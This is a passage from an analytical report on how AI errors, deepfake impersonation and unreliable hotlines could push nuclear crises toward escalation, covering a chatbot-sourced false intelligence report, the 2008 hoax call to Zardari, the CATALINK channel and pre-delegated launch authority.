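There was also no common rule that the analyst had broken. Schuler, citing CNN, says that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable and reliable, but they do not specify whom an analyst should consult before sending a report. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, and officials can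 easily see a second review as such a barrier. The gap may extend to nuclear forces. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted by Futurism, said he could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command and control.

The hidden origin of the finding probably did more damage than any of the other factors. Haste and trust in the chatbot explain why one analyst made a mistake, but not why nobody downstream caught it. Those readers could hardly correct for the use of AI when they didn't know about it. The analyst who misled the military that spring worked in Special Operations Command, and no enemy was involved. In August, before CNN reported the incident, the head of that command, Admiral Frank Bradley, said that AI-enabled intelligence analysis had made once-impossible missions feasible. He also warned that hostile users of AI were undermining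 leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

### Slovic and Lin on overload and blind spots

Two weeks after CNN's story, the psychologist Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin argued that AI could help cause a nuclear war even if people stayed formally in charge and nobody meant harm. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) combines Lin's earlier argument about information overload with Slovic's research on how people respond to mass death.

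Their main psychological concept is psychic numbing, the failure of feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a large city would end the war sooner and save American troops. Support for the strike was 31.6% among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those told it would kill 2 million.

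When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%. But support for using one or the other rose to 40%, because 100,000 deaths now looked moderate. As in Weiner's survey, the list of options changed people's answers.

The participants had accurate casualty figures, so Slovic and Lin conclude that better information alone cannot ensure that leaders give deaths proper weight. They add that attention is narrow, so an immediate goal, such as saving troops or stopping an attack, can crowd out consequences that are larger but harder to picture, such as ruined harvests and mass starvation.

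Slovic and Lin argue that AI adds to the problem because warnings, images and interpretations now arrive faster than people can absorb them. They describe a hypothetical exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official reads the movement as possible preparation for an attack. The official moves closer to a dangerous decision even though the AI made no mistake. Slovic and Lin therefore want institutions to protect leaders from their own worst impulses.

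The survey is good evidence for numbing but provides little evidence about AI, because its participants were members of the public who had no chatbot and no deadline. Numbing was strong but not total. If the two groups were about the same size, the gap of four percentage points between them is probably more than chance, though it is tiny beside a twentyfold difference in deaths.

The ship incident supports their argument about bias better than their argument about overload. Intercepting a nuclear shipment is a vivid, urgent goal, and it may have drawn attention away from the risk of a clash with China. McDermott (2026) calls this the prominence effect and lists it as one of four biases in leaders' decisions, along with overconfidence, the planning fallacy (expecting plans to go better than they usually do) and the illusion of validity (undue confidence in one's own judgement). The evidence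 for overload is weaker because, as far as anyone has reported, officers did not face many false leads about the ship, and one bad report was enough to mislead them.

### Johnson on AI-generated forecasts

James Johnson, who imagined hackers starting a war with a deepfake, has since written about AI that forecasts what an enemy will do. He distinguishes forecasting, which uses data to estimate how likely near-term events are, from foresight, which means imagining many possible futures so that a surprise is less of a shock. Generative AI can describe an imagined future vividly and give it a precise percentage likelihood. Johnson calls this "synthetic foresight" and fears that leaders will treat what was only imagined as a prediction.

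He expects harm in three ways. Repeated simulations of nuclear war could make it seem a normal thing to plan for. Software could label an ambiguous move as hostile. Each side's precautions could then confirm the other side's forecast. As an example of an ambiguous move, he cites Iran's retaliation for American strikes in 2025, when it attacked a US base in Qatar but took care to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised the restraint, but software might have recorded only aggression.

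Johnson illustrates the third route with a fictional crisis over Taiwan in 2028. An American system puts the chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa at 82%. American forces raise their alert level and disperse their aircraft. A Chinese system calculates a 91% probability that they are preparing to attack, and China mobilises its missile brigades. The American system treats the mobilisation as confirmation and raises its estimate to 95%.

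The American system is wrong to raise its estimate from 82% to 95% after the mobilisation. In odds, that is a rise from about 4.6 to 1 to 19 to 1, so by Bayes' rule the system has treated the mobilisation as roughly four times likelier if China was planning a strike than if it was not. But China was reacting to the American alert, and would probably have mobilised whether or not it was planning a strike. The likelihood ratio should therefore be close to 1, and the estimate should stay near 82%. Software that receives only reports about China would miss this, though an analyst who knew about the American alert could see it.

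Johnson wrote the fictional scenario with help from ChatGPT and similar models. He also mentions some contrary evidence. In a 2024 exercise about Taiwan, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, players slowed down to examine the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Johnson worries that such delay could raise tensions because commanders need speed. But when the decision is whether to use nuclear weapons, a pause to question an AI recommendation is mostly beneficial. He also accepts that the effects are not inevitable and that well-designed systems could support restraint.

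Forecasts of this kind would be harder to correct than the ship report. Officials could check the chatbot's claim against the actual cargo, but nobody can directly inspect what Beijing intends to do in four days.

### How AI could improve warning

Agahi, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in November 2026, describes several ways AI could reduce false alarms. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with the heat of known missiles. It could also check sensor readings for odd patterns that suggest a broken instrument, which would have helped with the faulty chip of June 1980. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar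 and other data and find connections analysts might miss.

AI might also help with warning over weeks or months. The contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine with 80% certainty four months ahead, according to Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024). One correct forecast is weak evidence unless we also know how often the system predicted wars that never happened. Fortune also reports that the company alerts governments to imminent North Korean missile launches, which are frequent enough for customers to check how accurate the alerts are. Johnson cites reports that analytic tools helped clarify activity at Pakistani bases during a recent crisis with India, making routine movements look less like nuclear preparations.

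Agahi's case is strongest for narrow tasks with known answers. Engineers can run launch-detection software on thousands of past launches and count its mistakes. The analyst who asked a chatbot about one ship had no comparable error rate. Even software that did well on past launches might have mistaken the 1979 exercise data for a real attack, because people had written the data to look real. Agahi also concedes that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which takes political and military context that AI may lack.

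Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, also sees potential benefits in using AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance and to plan operations, alongside significant risks. The practical dispute is therefore about which tasks to give AI and what people must do with its answers. According to a Fortune headline, American intelligence agencies think generative AI should be treated like a "crazy, drunk friend". That is sensible advice for an analyst, but it helps only readers who know that AI was used.

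### Checks for each step

Ordinary intelligence practice already contains most of what was missing in the ship case. The table matches a check to each step.

| Step | Question nobody is known to have asked | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot identifies the cargo | Does the manifest support this? | A specialist in nuclear equipment reads the original entry |
| The chatbot combines public material with intercepts | Which source supports which claim? | The analyst links each claim to its original item and drops any claim without one |
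| AI writes the report | Do readers know how the finding arose? | A label states what AI did, and a named person sets the confidence level |
| The report circulates | Would another analyst agree? | A second analyst works from the raw material without seeing the first answer |
| Forces prepare to act | Is the evidence good enough for this action? | Commanders re-examine the sources before aircraft take off |

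The second analyst is the most valuable of these, provided they work independently. Someone who reads only the finished report will mostly check its writing rather than its evidence. Another chatbot can't replace the analyst, because similar systems can make the same mistake, and Johnson warns that their agreement may create a false consensus. A second system can still list the claims that have no source so that a person can investigate them.

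Whoever plants a falsehood may also forge the original documents, so at least one check has to use evidence that an outsider could not have supplied. Tian Feng, a Chinese AI researcher, recommended the old practice of comparing several sources in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. That works only if the sources are independent of each other. For a ship, photographs from an American aircraft would be independent of a forged manifest, but a port's loading records might share the manifest's origin.

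No army has time to do all this for every report in a war. How much checking a report gets should depend on what it might lead to. A claim that could cause troops to board a nuclear power's ship deserves hours of checking, even if a claim about a truck does not. A fixed pause does not depend on anyone feeling suspicious, and Johnson suggests borrowing the practice from medicine, where doctors take a "diagnostic timeout" to go over their reasoning, and from aviation, where pilots work through a checklist before take-off.

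Missile warnings leave no time for a second analyst to start again from the raw data, so before a crisis, people have to test the software and decide how much weight to give its output. This work belongs in fail-safe reviews, which are official searches for ways nuclear systems could go wrong.

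## Impersonated officials and unreliable hotlines

A government can check an alarming report by asking the rival government about it, but this works only if somebody answers and is who they claim to be. In November 2008, an impostor using only a telephone, without AI, led Pakistan to put its air force on its highest alert against India.

### The 2008 call to President Zardari

On 28 November 2008, two days after gunmen began attacking Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, reached Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, by phone. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which broke the story, reported that Zardari was conciliatory. The caller ignored this and threatened military action unless Pakistan acted immediately against the people behind the attacks.

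Many of Zardari's staff concluded that India was preparing for war. The prime minister hurried back from Lahore. The air force flew patrols over the capital with live ammunition, and a security official told reporters that Pakistan might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. A diplomat who knew about the calls confirmed Dawn's account to Reuters. The newspaper did not report any change to Pakistan's nuclear forces.

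Pakistan appealed to Washington, and the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, phoned the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night. He told her he had spoken only to Pakistan's foreign minister and that their conversation had been cordial. The foreign minister confirmed this publicly on Saturday, and tension had eased by late that evening, about 24 hours after the hoax call. Mukherjee said he first heard about the hoax call from "third countries", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). Pakistan's foreign minister was in Delhi that night and could have asked Mukherjee about it directly, but his government sent a plane to bring him home.

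Zardari's staff were supposed to follow a procedure for such calls: write down the number and the message, consult the foreign ministry and Pakistan's mission in Delhi, and then call back. Dawn's sources said the staff did none of this. Pakistan's information minister insisted that they had verified the call, and cited a caller ID that showed an official number at the Indian ministry, Dawn reported the next day. Caller ID is weak evidence because callers can fake it. Calling the ministry back on that number would have been a much better check.

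A year later, unnamed investigators identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani jail who had a secret mobile phone. According to the investigators cited in Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war*, he had first rung Mukherjee's office, posing as Zardari. The operator started checking and told him the minister would be in touch. The investigators thought the Indian number on Pakistan's display came from this check. Sheikh also tried to reach Rice, but American security checks stopped him. If the investigators are right, he tried much the same hoax on three governments and fooled only Pakistan's, which had skipped its checks.

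The confusion lasted several more days. On 1 December an Indian foreign ministry official told American diplomats that Mukherjee had phoned Zardari. India's national security adviser contradicted her that day, and she corrected herself on 3 December. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, which draws on leaked American cables, says the US ambassador suspected an innocent mistake. Mukherjee's office had prepared talking points in case Zardari called, and she may have assumed that he had.

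### Deepfakes of Zelensky, Putin and Rubio

A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In 2023 another made some people believe that President Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to announce a full mobilisation. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), an article in Foreign Affairs, cites both as warnings of what a forgery might do in a nuclear crisis. Both deepfakes were public, so the real presidents could contradict them on camera. A person impersonated on a private call can't do the same, because he doesn't know the call has happened.

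In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and privately contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio* reports that at least two of them received voicemails, and that the State Department thought the impersonator wanted information or access to accounts. The account's display name looked like an official email address but was not a working one, according to ASIS International, a security association.

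Lee (2025) reported in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* that an American official called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". Goldman (2025) found no public evidence that any recipient was fooled. The State Department warned its embassies on 3 July, more than two weeks after the account appeared. That was soon enough for an attempt to steal passwords, but a warning in a missile crisis would have to come much faster.

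| Incident | Who was deceived | For how long | What checking worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Zardari, 2008 | The president and his staff | About 24 hours | Rice asked the real minister |
| Zelensky deepfake, 2022 | Possibly some viewers | No reliable measure | The real president could deny it publicly |
| Putin deepfake, 2023 | Some viewers | No reliable measure | The real president could deny it publicly |
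| Rubio messages, 2025 | Nobody, as far as is known | Over two weeks until the general warning | Not disclosed |

Impersonators using their own voices have deceived more leaders than AI is known to have. *Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022) lists about twenty successful hoax calls to senior politicians since 2003, most of them by the Russian comedians Vovan and Lexus. The victims include Emmanuel Macron, Boris Johnson and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. In 2020 Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, talked for ten minutes with a man he took for the UN secretary-general. Some later accounts describe that call as a deepfake, but Walker treats it as an ordinary prank and attributes such lapses mostly to poor procedure. In 2022 someone posing as a Ukrainian embassy aide reached Britain's defence secretary by emailing a government department, which forwarded the message to the defence ministry.

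Walker's list leaves out failed attempts, so we can't use it to estimate how often such calls succeed. It does suggest that leaders are bad at recognising one another and that meeting at summits makes them overestimate how well they know a colleague's voice. AI makes impersonation easier by reproducing the right voice and face, and it lets one person attempt many calls. The check that Pakistan skipped in 2008, calling back on a number that staff already hold, is still a good one because a better imitation doesn't defeat it.

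### Four ways compromised communications aggravate a crisis

Zardari's staff believed a false message. Every publicised hoax also makes officials more likely to doubt real messages. An official who has been fooled once may dismiss a genuine reassurance or lose an hour verifying it.

Sometimes a leader's message does not get through at all. On 11 September 2001, Putin was worried that American nuclear forces had raised their alert level and tried to call President George W. Bush. The White House could not connect them because it could not reach Bush on his aircraft, according to Walker and Wehsener's *To the Point of Failure* (2022).

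Finally, people may read silence as hostile. In 1961 the link between NORAD and Strategic Air Command failed by accident, which cut the bomber headquarters off from three missile-warning systems. Officers there wondered whether an attack had begun. Their suspicion was reasonable, since armed forces plan to destroy an enemy's communications at the start of a war.

When leaders have only minutes, the most dangerous of these failures is probably interpreting silence as hostile. A country launching a surprise attack would be unlikely to call first to announce it, so a threatening call adds little to the evidence that missiles are in the air. But an attacker might well cut the lines or refuse to answer. Silence can also occur without a skilled forger, for example when a cable breaks or a president is on an aircraft, and there is no sender to authenticate. It also leaves leaders without a way to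 correct other false information. Over a day or more, a falsehood that leaders believe is likely to do more harm than silence, as it did in 2008, because armed forces have time to act on it.

This ranking is based more on reasoning than on cases. The officers in 1961 did not launch anything, and Putin's failed call did not lead to escalation. Some states also treat lost contact with their leaders as a condition for launching, which would make silence even more dangerous.

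An unanswered hotline call is more alarming when the line usually works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor alarm has put the probability of an attack at 50%, and the rival's leader does not answer. An attacker would ignore the call 95% of the time. If an innocent government would also miss it half the time, the silence raises the probability of attack to about 66%. If an innocent government would miss only one call in 20, the probability rises to 95%. Because silence on a reliable hotline is so alarming, anyone who wants a war has a reason to sabotage it. Leaders need to know whether the other side is ignoring them or the line has failed.

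### How hotlines work and why calls go unanswered

A hotline is a standing channel for urgent messages between rival leaders or armed forces. The best known links Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the two leaders sometimes took many hours, and the two governments opened a direct teletype link in August 1963. Text gives translators and leaders time to read carefully, though popular legend made the link a red telephone. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes later upgrades: a satellite connection in 1978, fax machines by 1986 and a computer network for email in 2008. Operators tested the link every hour with passages from Shakespeare, Mark Twain and Chekhov, according to RealClearHistory's *U.S.-Soviet Hotline a Symbol of Cold War Cooperation* (2018).

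Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said in June 2026 that the lines to Washington still worked, according to Life.ru's *Горячие линии работают* (2026). In October, his colleague Alexander Grushko said that Russia and NATO had an emergency channel and used it when necessary, as Kommersant's *МИД России* (2026) reported. Neither official said how quickly anyone answers on these channels.

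The military line between the United States and China has often failed because China chose not to talk. Under a 2008 agreement, one side requests a call and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) quotes a former Pentagon adviser on the March 2009 incident in which Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship: "No one answered. It just rang." The two sides talked about 24 hours later. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from Lloyd Austin. Beijing said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

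The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* says Bush tried 12 times to reach President Jiang Zemin after two military aircraft collided in 2001. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* notes that Beijing has repeatedly avoided its hotline with the Philippines but agreed to set one up with Vietnam.

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) gives several reasons for these refusals. Chinese leaders think hotlines encourage American risk-taking, as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed, and Chinese strategists see a crisis partly as a chance to gain leverage. Officials below the top leadership also cannot reply until the leaders have settled on a position, which may take days. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy cited by Walker and Wehsener, says Beijing also fears that rivals will use hotlines to spread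 disinformation.

The defence line did work in autumn 2020, when Beijing feared that President Donald Trump might provoke a military crisis before the election. America's top general, Mark Milley, got through to reassure his Chinese counterpart. China may be readier to talk when it fears an attack than when it wants to register anger. If so, the line would be more useful in a nuclear crisis than its record suggests, but one success is weak evidence for this.

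### The four failures in "Securing the Signal"

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, has studied how such channels fail. *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025) describes two diplomatic and two technical failures, along with remedies.

| Failure | Example | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides have no shared rules for using the line | The US–Russian military line in Syria | Voluntary norms, such as round-the-clock staffing and no threats | Mistrust slows agreement |
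| One side uses the line for threats or delay | China puts better relations before better communication | Regular practice and advance notice of missile tests, alongside the same norms | May expose sensitive military activity |
| AI impersonates a leader | A fake video of Kyiv's mayor | Biometric checks, such as fingerprints or iris scans | Privacy concerns and incompatible systems |
| An electromagnetic pulse or cyberattack disables the line | Sabotage of infrastructure in a crisis | A hardened mesh network, whose many relays can route around damage | High cost, and a rival may see it as preparation for war |

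The Syrian case is the most instructive because the equipment worked, so better encryption would not have helped. Russia had begun using the line for vague threats, and each side came to doubt the other's sincerity. Russia then warned American forces to leave a position it was about to attack, and they replied that they were staying. Steins says Russia misread their intent and attacked anyway, suffering dozens of casualties.

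The biometric proposal is weaker. Steins includes voiceprints among the options but rates their risk of misuse as high, and the voice is what AI imitates best. Iris scans rate better, but a scan proves only who is at the device, and only if the receiving government trusts the sender's device. Steins also suggests preset codes for simple messages such as "No launch detected", which would save time with any authentication method.

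The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) reports on an exercise the institute held in Geneva on 18 February 2026. Diplomats, policy experts and technologists played four fictional nuclear-armed countries whose internet and secure military links had failed after damage to undersea cables. As more systems failed, players found it harder to tell deliberate deception from technical faults. Some tried to reach each other through social media and public speeches, but the other players had no good way to judge whether these messages were credible. Intermediaries could vouch for a message but took too long.

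These findings are preliminary. The institute's account describes no comparison group with working lines, so it is unclear how much the failures changed players' decisions. The organisers also have an interest in the result, because they want governments to adopt their communication system. Still, the confusion the players describe resembles that of 1961, when the officers had to guess whether a dead line meant a fault or a war.

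### CATALINK

CATALINK is the institute's design for a last-resort channel among the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. It grew out of meetings at Stanford University in 2019. A leader or aide would type a message to one or more counterparts on a deliberately simple device called the Puck. A second component, the Broker, would choose a route, and the message could travel over a permanently active mesh network that uses several kinds of radio and other links. The system would supplement existing hotlines and stay separate from each state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

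CATALINK guards against impersonation with secret encryption keys, which two leaders' representatives must swap in person before the leaders can exchange messages, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*. A forger who perfectly copied a president's face and voice would still lack the key. Each state would build its own devices from a public design and parts it trusts, so no government would have to accept a rival's hardware. A stolen device or a disloyal aide could still cause trouble, so the original design also calls for passwords, security keys and codes that warn of a compromised system.

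The device's slowness is a serious weakness. Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), which sets out the original design, estimates that it would take about ten minutes at best, with an operator waiting at the other end, to start the device, send a message, and have someone decrypt, translate and read it. A question and an answer would therefore take about 20 minutes. If a president asked about a suspected intercontinental attack three minutes after launch, the reply would arrive around minute 23. The last chance to fire threatened missiles comes between minutes 22 and 26. If the missile came from a nearby submarine, the reply would arrive after it exploded. Messages translated and agreed in advance could greatly shorten the exchange, and they deserve priority over almost any other feature.

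CATALINK also needs governments willing to use it, and the obstacle is political rather than financial. The 2020 plan estimated that a prototype Puck would cost $10–12 million and developing the network roughly $18–22 million, which is tiny compared with the cost of nuclear forces. But Switzerland and Germany, which fund the project, have no nuclear weapons, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) still treats interest from nuclear-armed states as a future step.

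No device can make Beijing reply, but one might make replying easier. Freeman and McFarland pass on a suggestion by Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, for a text line that lets staff acknowledge a message without formally answering it. A junior officer could then show that the line works and that someone is reading, without committing the leadership to anything. CATALINK's planned read receipt would go out only once the recipient's device decrypts the message. A separate automatic receipt from the network would let the sender distinguish a message that arrived unopened from one that never arrived.

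### Four measures to track

Governments could track whether their channels are getting better or worse with four measures, preferably for each pair of rivals.

| Measure | How to record it | A past result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a counterpart | Minutes from the first attempt until someone with authority responds | About 24 hours between the US and China in 2009 |
| Share of test calls answered | Unannounced calls at all hours, some asking for a senior officer | Chinese staff answered American test calls but put off sensitive ones |
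| Number of independent routes | Links that share no cable, satellite, power supply or operator | One set of cable failures disabled several systems in the Geneva scenario |
| Time to authenticate | Minutes from a message's arrival until staff confirm or reject the sender | About a day for the call to Zardari |

Each measure can mislead if governments record it carelessly. David Sedney, who negotiated the American line to China, told Fortune that Chinese staff also picked up for holiday greetings. A perfect score on routine tests would have hidden the problem, so some tests must require a decision from a senior person. Averages can also hide the slowest responses, which matter most because a crisis may come at a bad hour.

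Tests of how staff authenticate callers should measure errors as well as speed. Zardari's staff put the impostor through quickly, so they would have scored well on a test of speed alone. Test calls from both fake and real foreign officials could measure how often staff let impostors through and how often they turn real officials away.

Routes need to be counted properly because backups add less reliability when they can fail together. If three routes each work 90% of the time and fail independently, at least one of them works 99.9% of the time. If all three depend on the same cable, the figure may be little better than 90%. The time needed to connect and the time needed to authenticate should also be added together and compared with decision time. A line that takes eight minutes to connect and five to authenticate uses 13 minutes before any discussion begins.

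Publishing the results would show saboteurs where to strike, so rivals would do better to exchange them privately. Either side could start timing its own calls and testing its own staff without the other's permission.

### What a genuine message can't prove

Authentication establishes who sent a message, not whether it is true. When Russia's defence minister called Western ministers about a Ukrainian dirty bomb in October 2022, the ministers knew who was speaking, but his story was false. An authenticated sender can also be honestly mistaken. The Indian diplomat who wrongly confirmed Mukherjee's call in 2008 was speaking to people who knew her.

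Leaders also use genuine channels to threaten. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty hotline messages. President Lyndon Johnson tried to reassure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Israel was stopping its attacks on Syria. Kosygin replied that his information contradicted this, and warned of a clash leading to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The exchange eventually helped to arrange a ceasefire, but Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at one critical moment.

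A denial is much better at settling what someone said than whether missiles are on their way, and the same limit applies to the deepfake hotline proposed for India and Pakistan. Mukherjee was the best possible witness to whether he had threatened Zardari, and his answer fitted what Pakistan's foreign minister knew. A government that denied launching an attack would have to offer something the other side could check against its own radar tracks, such as the time and course of a test launch.

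## Launch authority given in advance

Some governments tell their officers in advance what to do if they lose contact with the leadership, and the instructions can include firing nuclear weapons. A false report that the leader is dead, or a communications failure that looks like the result of an attack, could then lead to a launch that the leader never ordered.

States arrange launch authority in four basic ways, sometimes in combination. Under sole authority, only one person can order nuclear use, as in the United States. Pre-delegated launch authority gives subordinates advance permission to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions without a new order. Succession passes a dead leader's full authority to the next person in line, who then makes a new decision. Under automatic retaliation, a machine or a standing plan triggers a launch once certain conditions are met. This is semi-automatic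 if a person still has to act at the last step.

A commander with pre-delegated launch authority only has to judge whether events meet the conditions the leader set, whereas a successor to the leader can reassess the situation and decide not to fire. If an attacker falsifies the evidence for those conditions, a commander who follows the instructions exactly may still launch by mistake.

### Why leaders give the authority away

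Under the always/never rule, nuclear weapons must work whenever the leader orders their use and never otherwise. In their 2017 comparison of nuclear and cyber command, *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians control these weapons much more tightly than ordinary ones. A safeguard that helps meet one demand often makes another harder to meet. For example, if a weapon needs a code that only the president can release, no officer can fire it without permission, but nobody can fire it at all if a first strike kills the president and destroys the code.

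If only a country's leaders can order a nuclear launch, an enemy has a reason to attack them first, in a decapitation strike. Communications that could survive any attack would reduce this risk, but Feaver and Geers think they would be prohibitively expensive even if they were possible. They also doubt that succession would work in time. American law passes the presidency to the vice president, then to two leaders of Congress and then to the cabinet. A nuclear attack could kill many of them at once, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. If authority passed down the military chain instead, communication links that failed, recovered and failed again could leave several people each believing they were in command. Pre-delegation, which gives commanders launch authority in advance, avoids these problems and costs almost nothing.

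Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that the more a country fears losing its ability to retaliate, the more attractive risky automation will look. They add that a ruler who fears a coup may prefer automation because it keeps control of the weapons with a few trusted people.

### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

The best-documented case is American. On 22 May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a stand-in. The commanders who received this authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Officials then spent more than two years writing detailed instructions. Burr (2001) published these instructions, with some passages still secret, in *First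 Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.

The instructions covered a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault on American forces abroad. They did not clearly separate nuclear from conventional assaults, so a Soviet tank invasion of West Germany could have qualified. According to a summary by the National Security Archive, commanders could act without consulting the president only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or at sea, such as incoming bombers. In other cases, they had to do everything they could to reach the president without risking the loss of their forces. If the president was unreachable after an attack on American forces overseas, they could strike the attackers but not Soviet territory. If the United States was under attack, the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to strike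 the Soviet Union.

Worried about false information, Eisenhower tightened the drafts of the instructions so that no commander would assume launch authority "through accident or misinformation", a phrase that appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. He said letting a local commander decide "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven senior commanders to read the instructions.

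The surviving texts differ on what would count as evidence of an attack. The Strategic Air Command version appears to set two separate conditions, that officers have authenticated a nuclear attack through procedures the president approved and that they cannot reach the Joint Chiefs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to use all available means to find out whether an attack had occurred, and to identify every possible communications link in advance. But once these procedures had shown that communication was impossible, he could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States".

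In the Atlantic version, then, a loss of communications could count as evidence of an attack. The section on retaliation refers back to a numbered procedure for authenticating an attack, which is probably this one, though censors removed too much of the document to be sure. If so, the loss of communications alone could have satisfied both conditions.

Later presidents kept the instructions in "basically the same" form through the 1960s, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Lyndon Johnson denied during the 1964 election campaign that such authority existed. In October 1968 his advisers proposed changes to Furtherance, a plan that applied if the president was dead or missing. Feaver and Geers report that the plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and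 China. The advisers wanted to let commanders strike only one of the two countries, and to keep the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear.

The government reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke at least some of these permissions. In 1998, unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). Their current status is not public.

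### The Soviet Perimeter system

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart. In the New York Times article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) identified the launches as a test of a secret system, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", for retaliating after the Soviet leadership was dead. Blair wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically.

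Later accounts describe the Soviet Dead Hand system as semi-automatic. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that someone first had to activate the system, which then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected signs of one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If it found none, it transferred launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker. *Dead Hand System*, a page on the hobbyist wiki HFUnderground, adds that the system shut down if the link still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour.

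Perimeter's 1984 launches are documented, but descriptions of how the system worked come mainly from researchers and former insiders. They leave it unclear how much freedom the officer in the bunker had to refuse. The system may still be active in some form.

A forged video could not have satisfied these conditions, because the sensors needed physical signs of an explosion. Deception could have had more effect earlier, by persuading frightened leaders to activate the system.

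### North Korea's 2022 law

On 8 September 2022 North Korea adopted a law that gives its leader, Kim Jong Un, "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. The law also requires a strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the nuclear command system. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this as a warning against decapitation strikes, which South Korea and the United States have practised in joint exercises.

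In North Korea's nuclear law, "automatically" probably does not mean by computer, because the law also provides for an organisation of Kim's appointees to assist him from decision to execution. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) infers that Kim would prepare an order in advance to launch whatever weapons were available at fixed targets, and that surviving officials would not be expected to reconsider it. This would suit a ruler who distrusts his generals and does not want to create a rival by naming a successor. It would also leave Kim as a single point of failure. If he doubted that the order would get through, he would be under pressure to fire while he still could.

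In May 2026 several newspapers reported the automatic strike as a new rule, although the wording they quoted is almost the same as in 2022. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* quotes Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, as saying "Iran was the wake-up call", referring to the American and Israeli strikes that killed much of Iran's leadership.

Reddy (2026) reports in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* that North Korea's parliament amended the constitution in March and the government published the full text in November. Article 89, as translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture*, allows Kim Jong Un to delegate authority to use nuclear forces. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the recipient is the Nuclear Forces Command,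 and it is highly probable that the provision changes nothing in practice.

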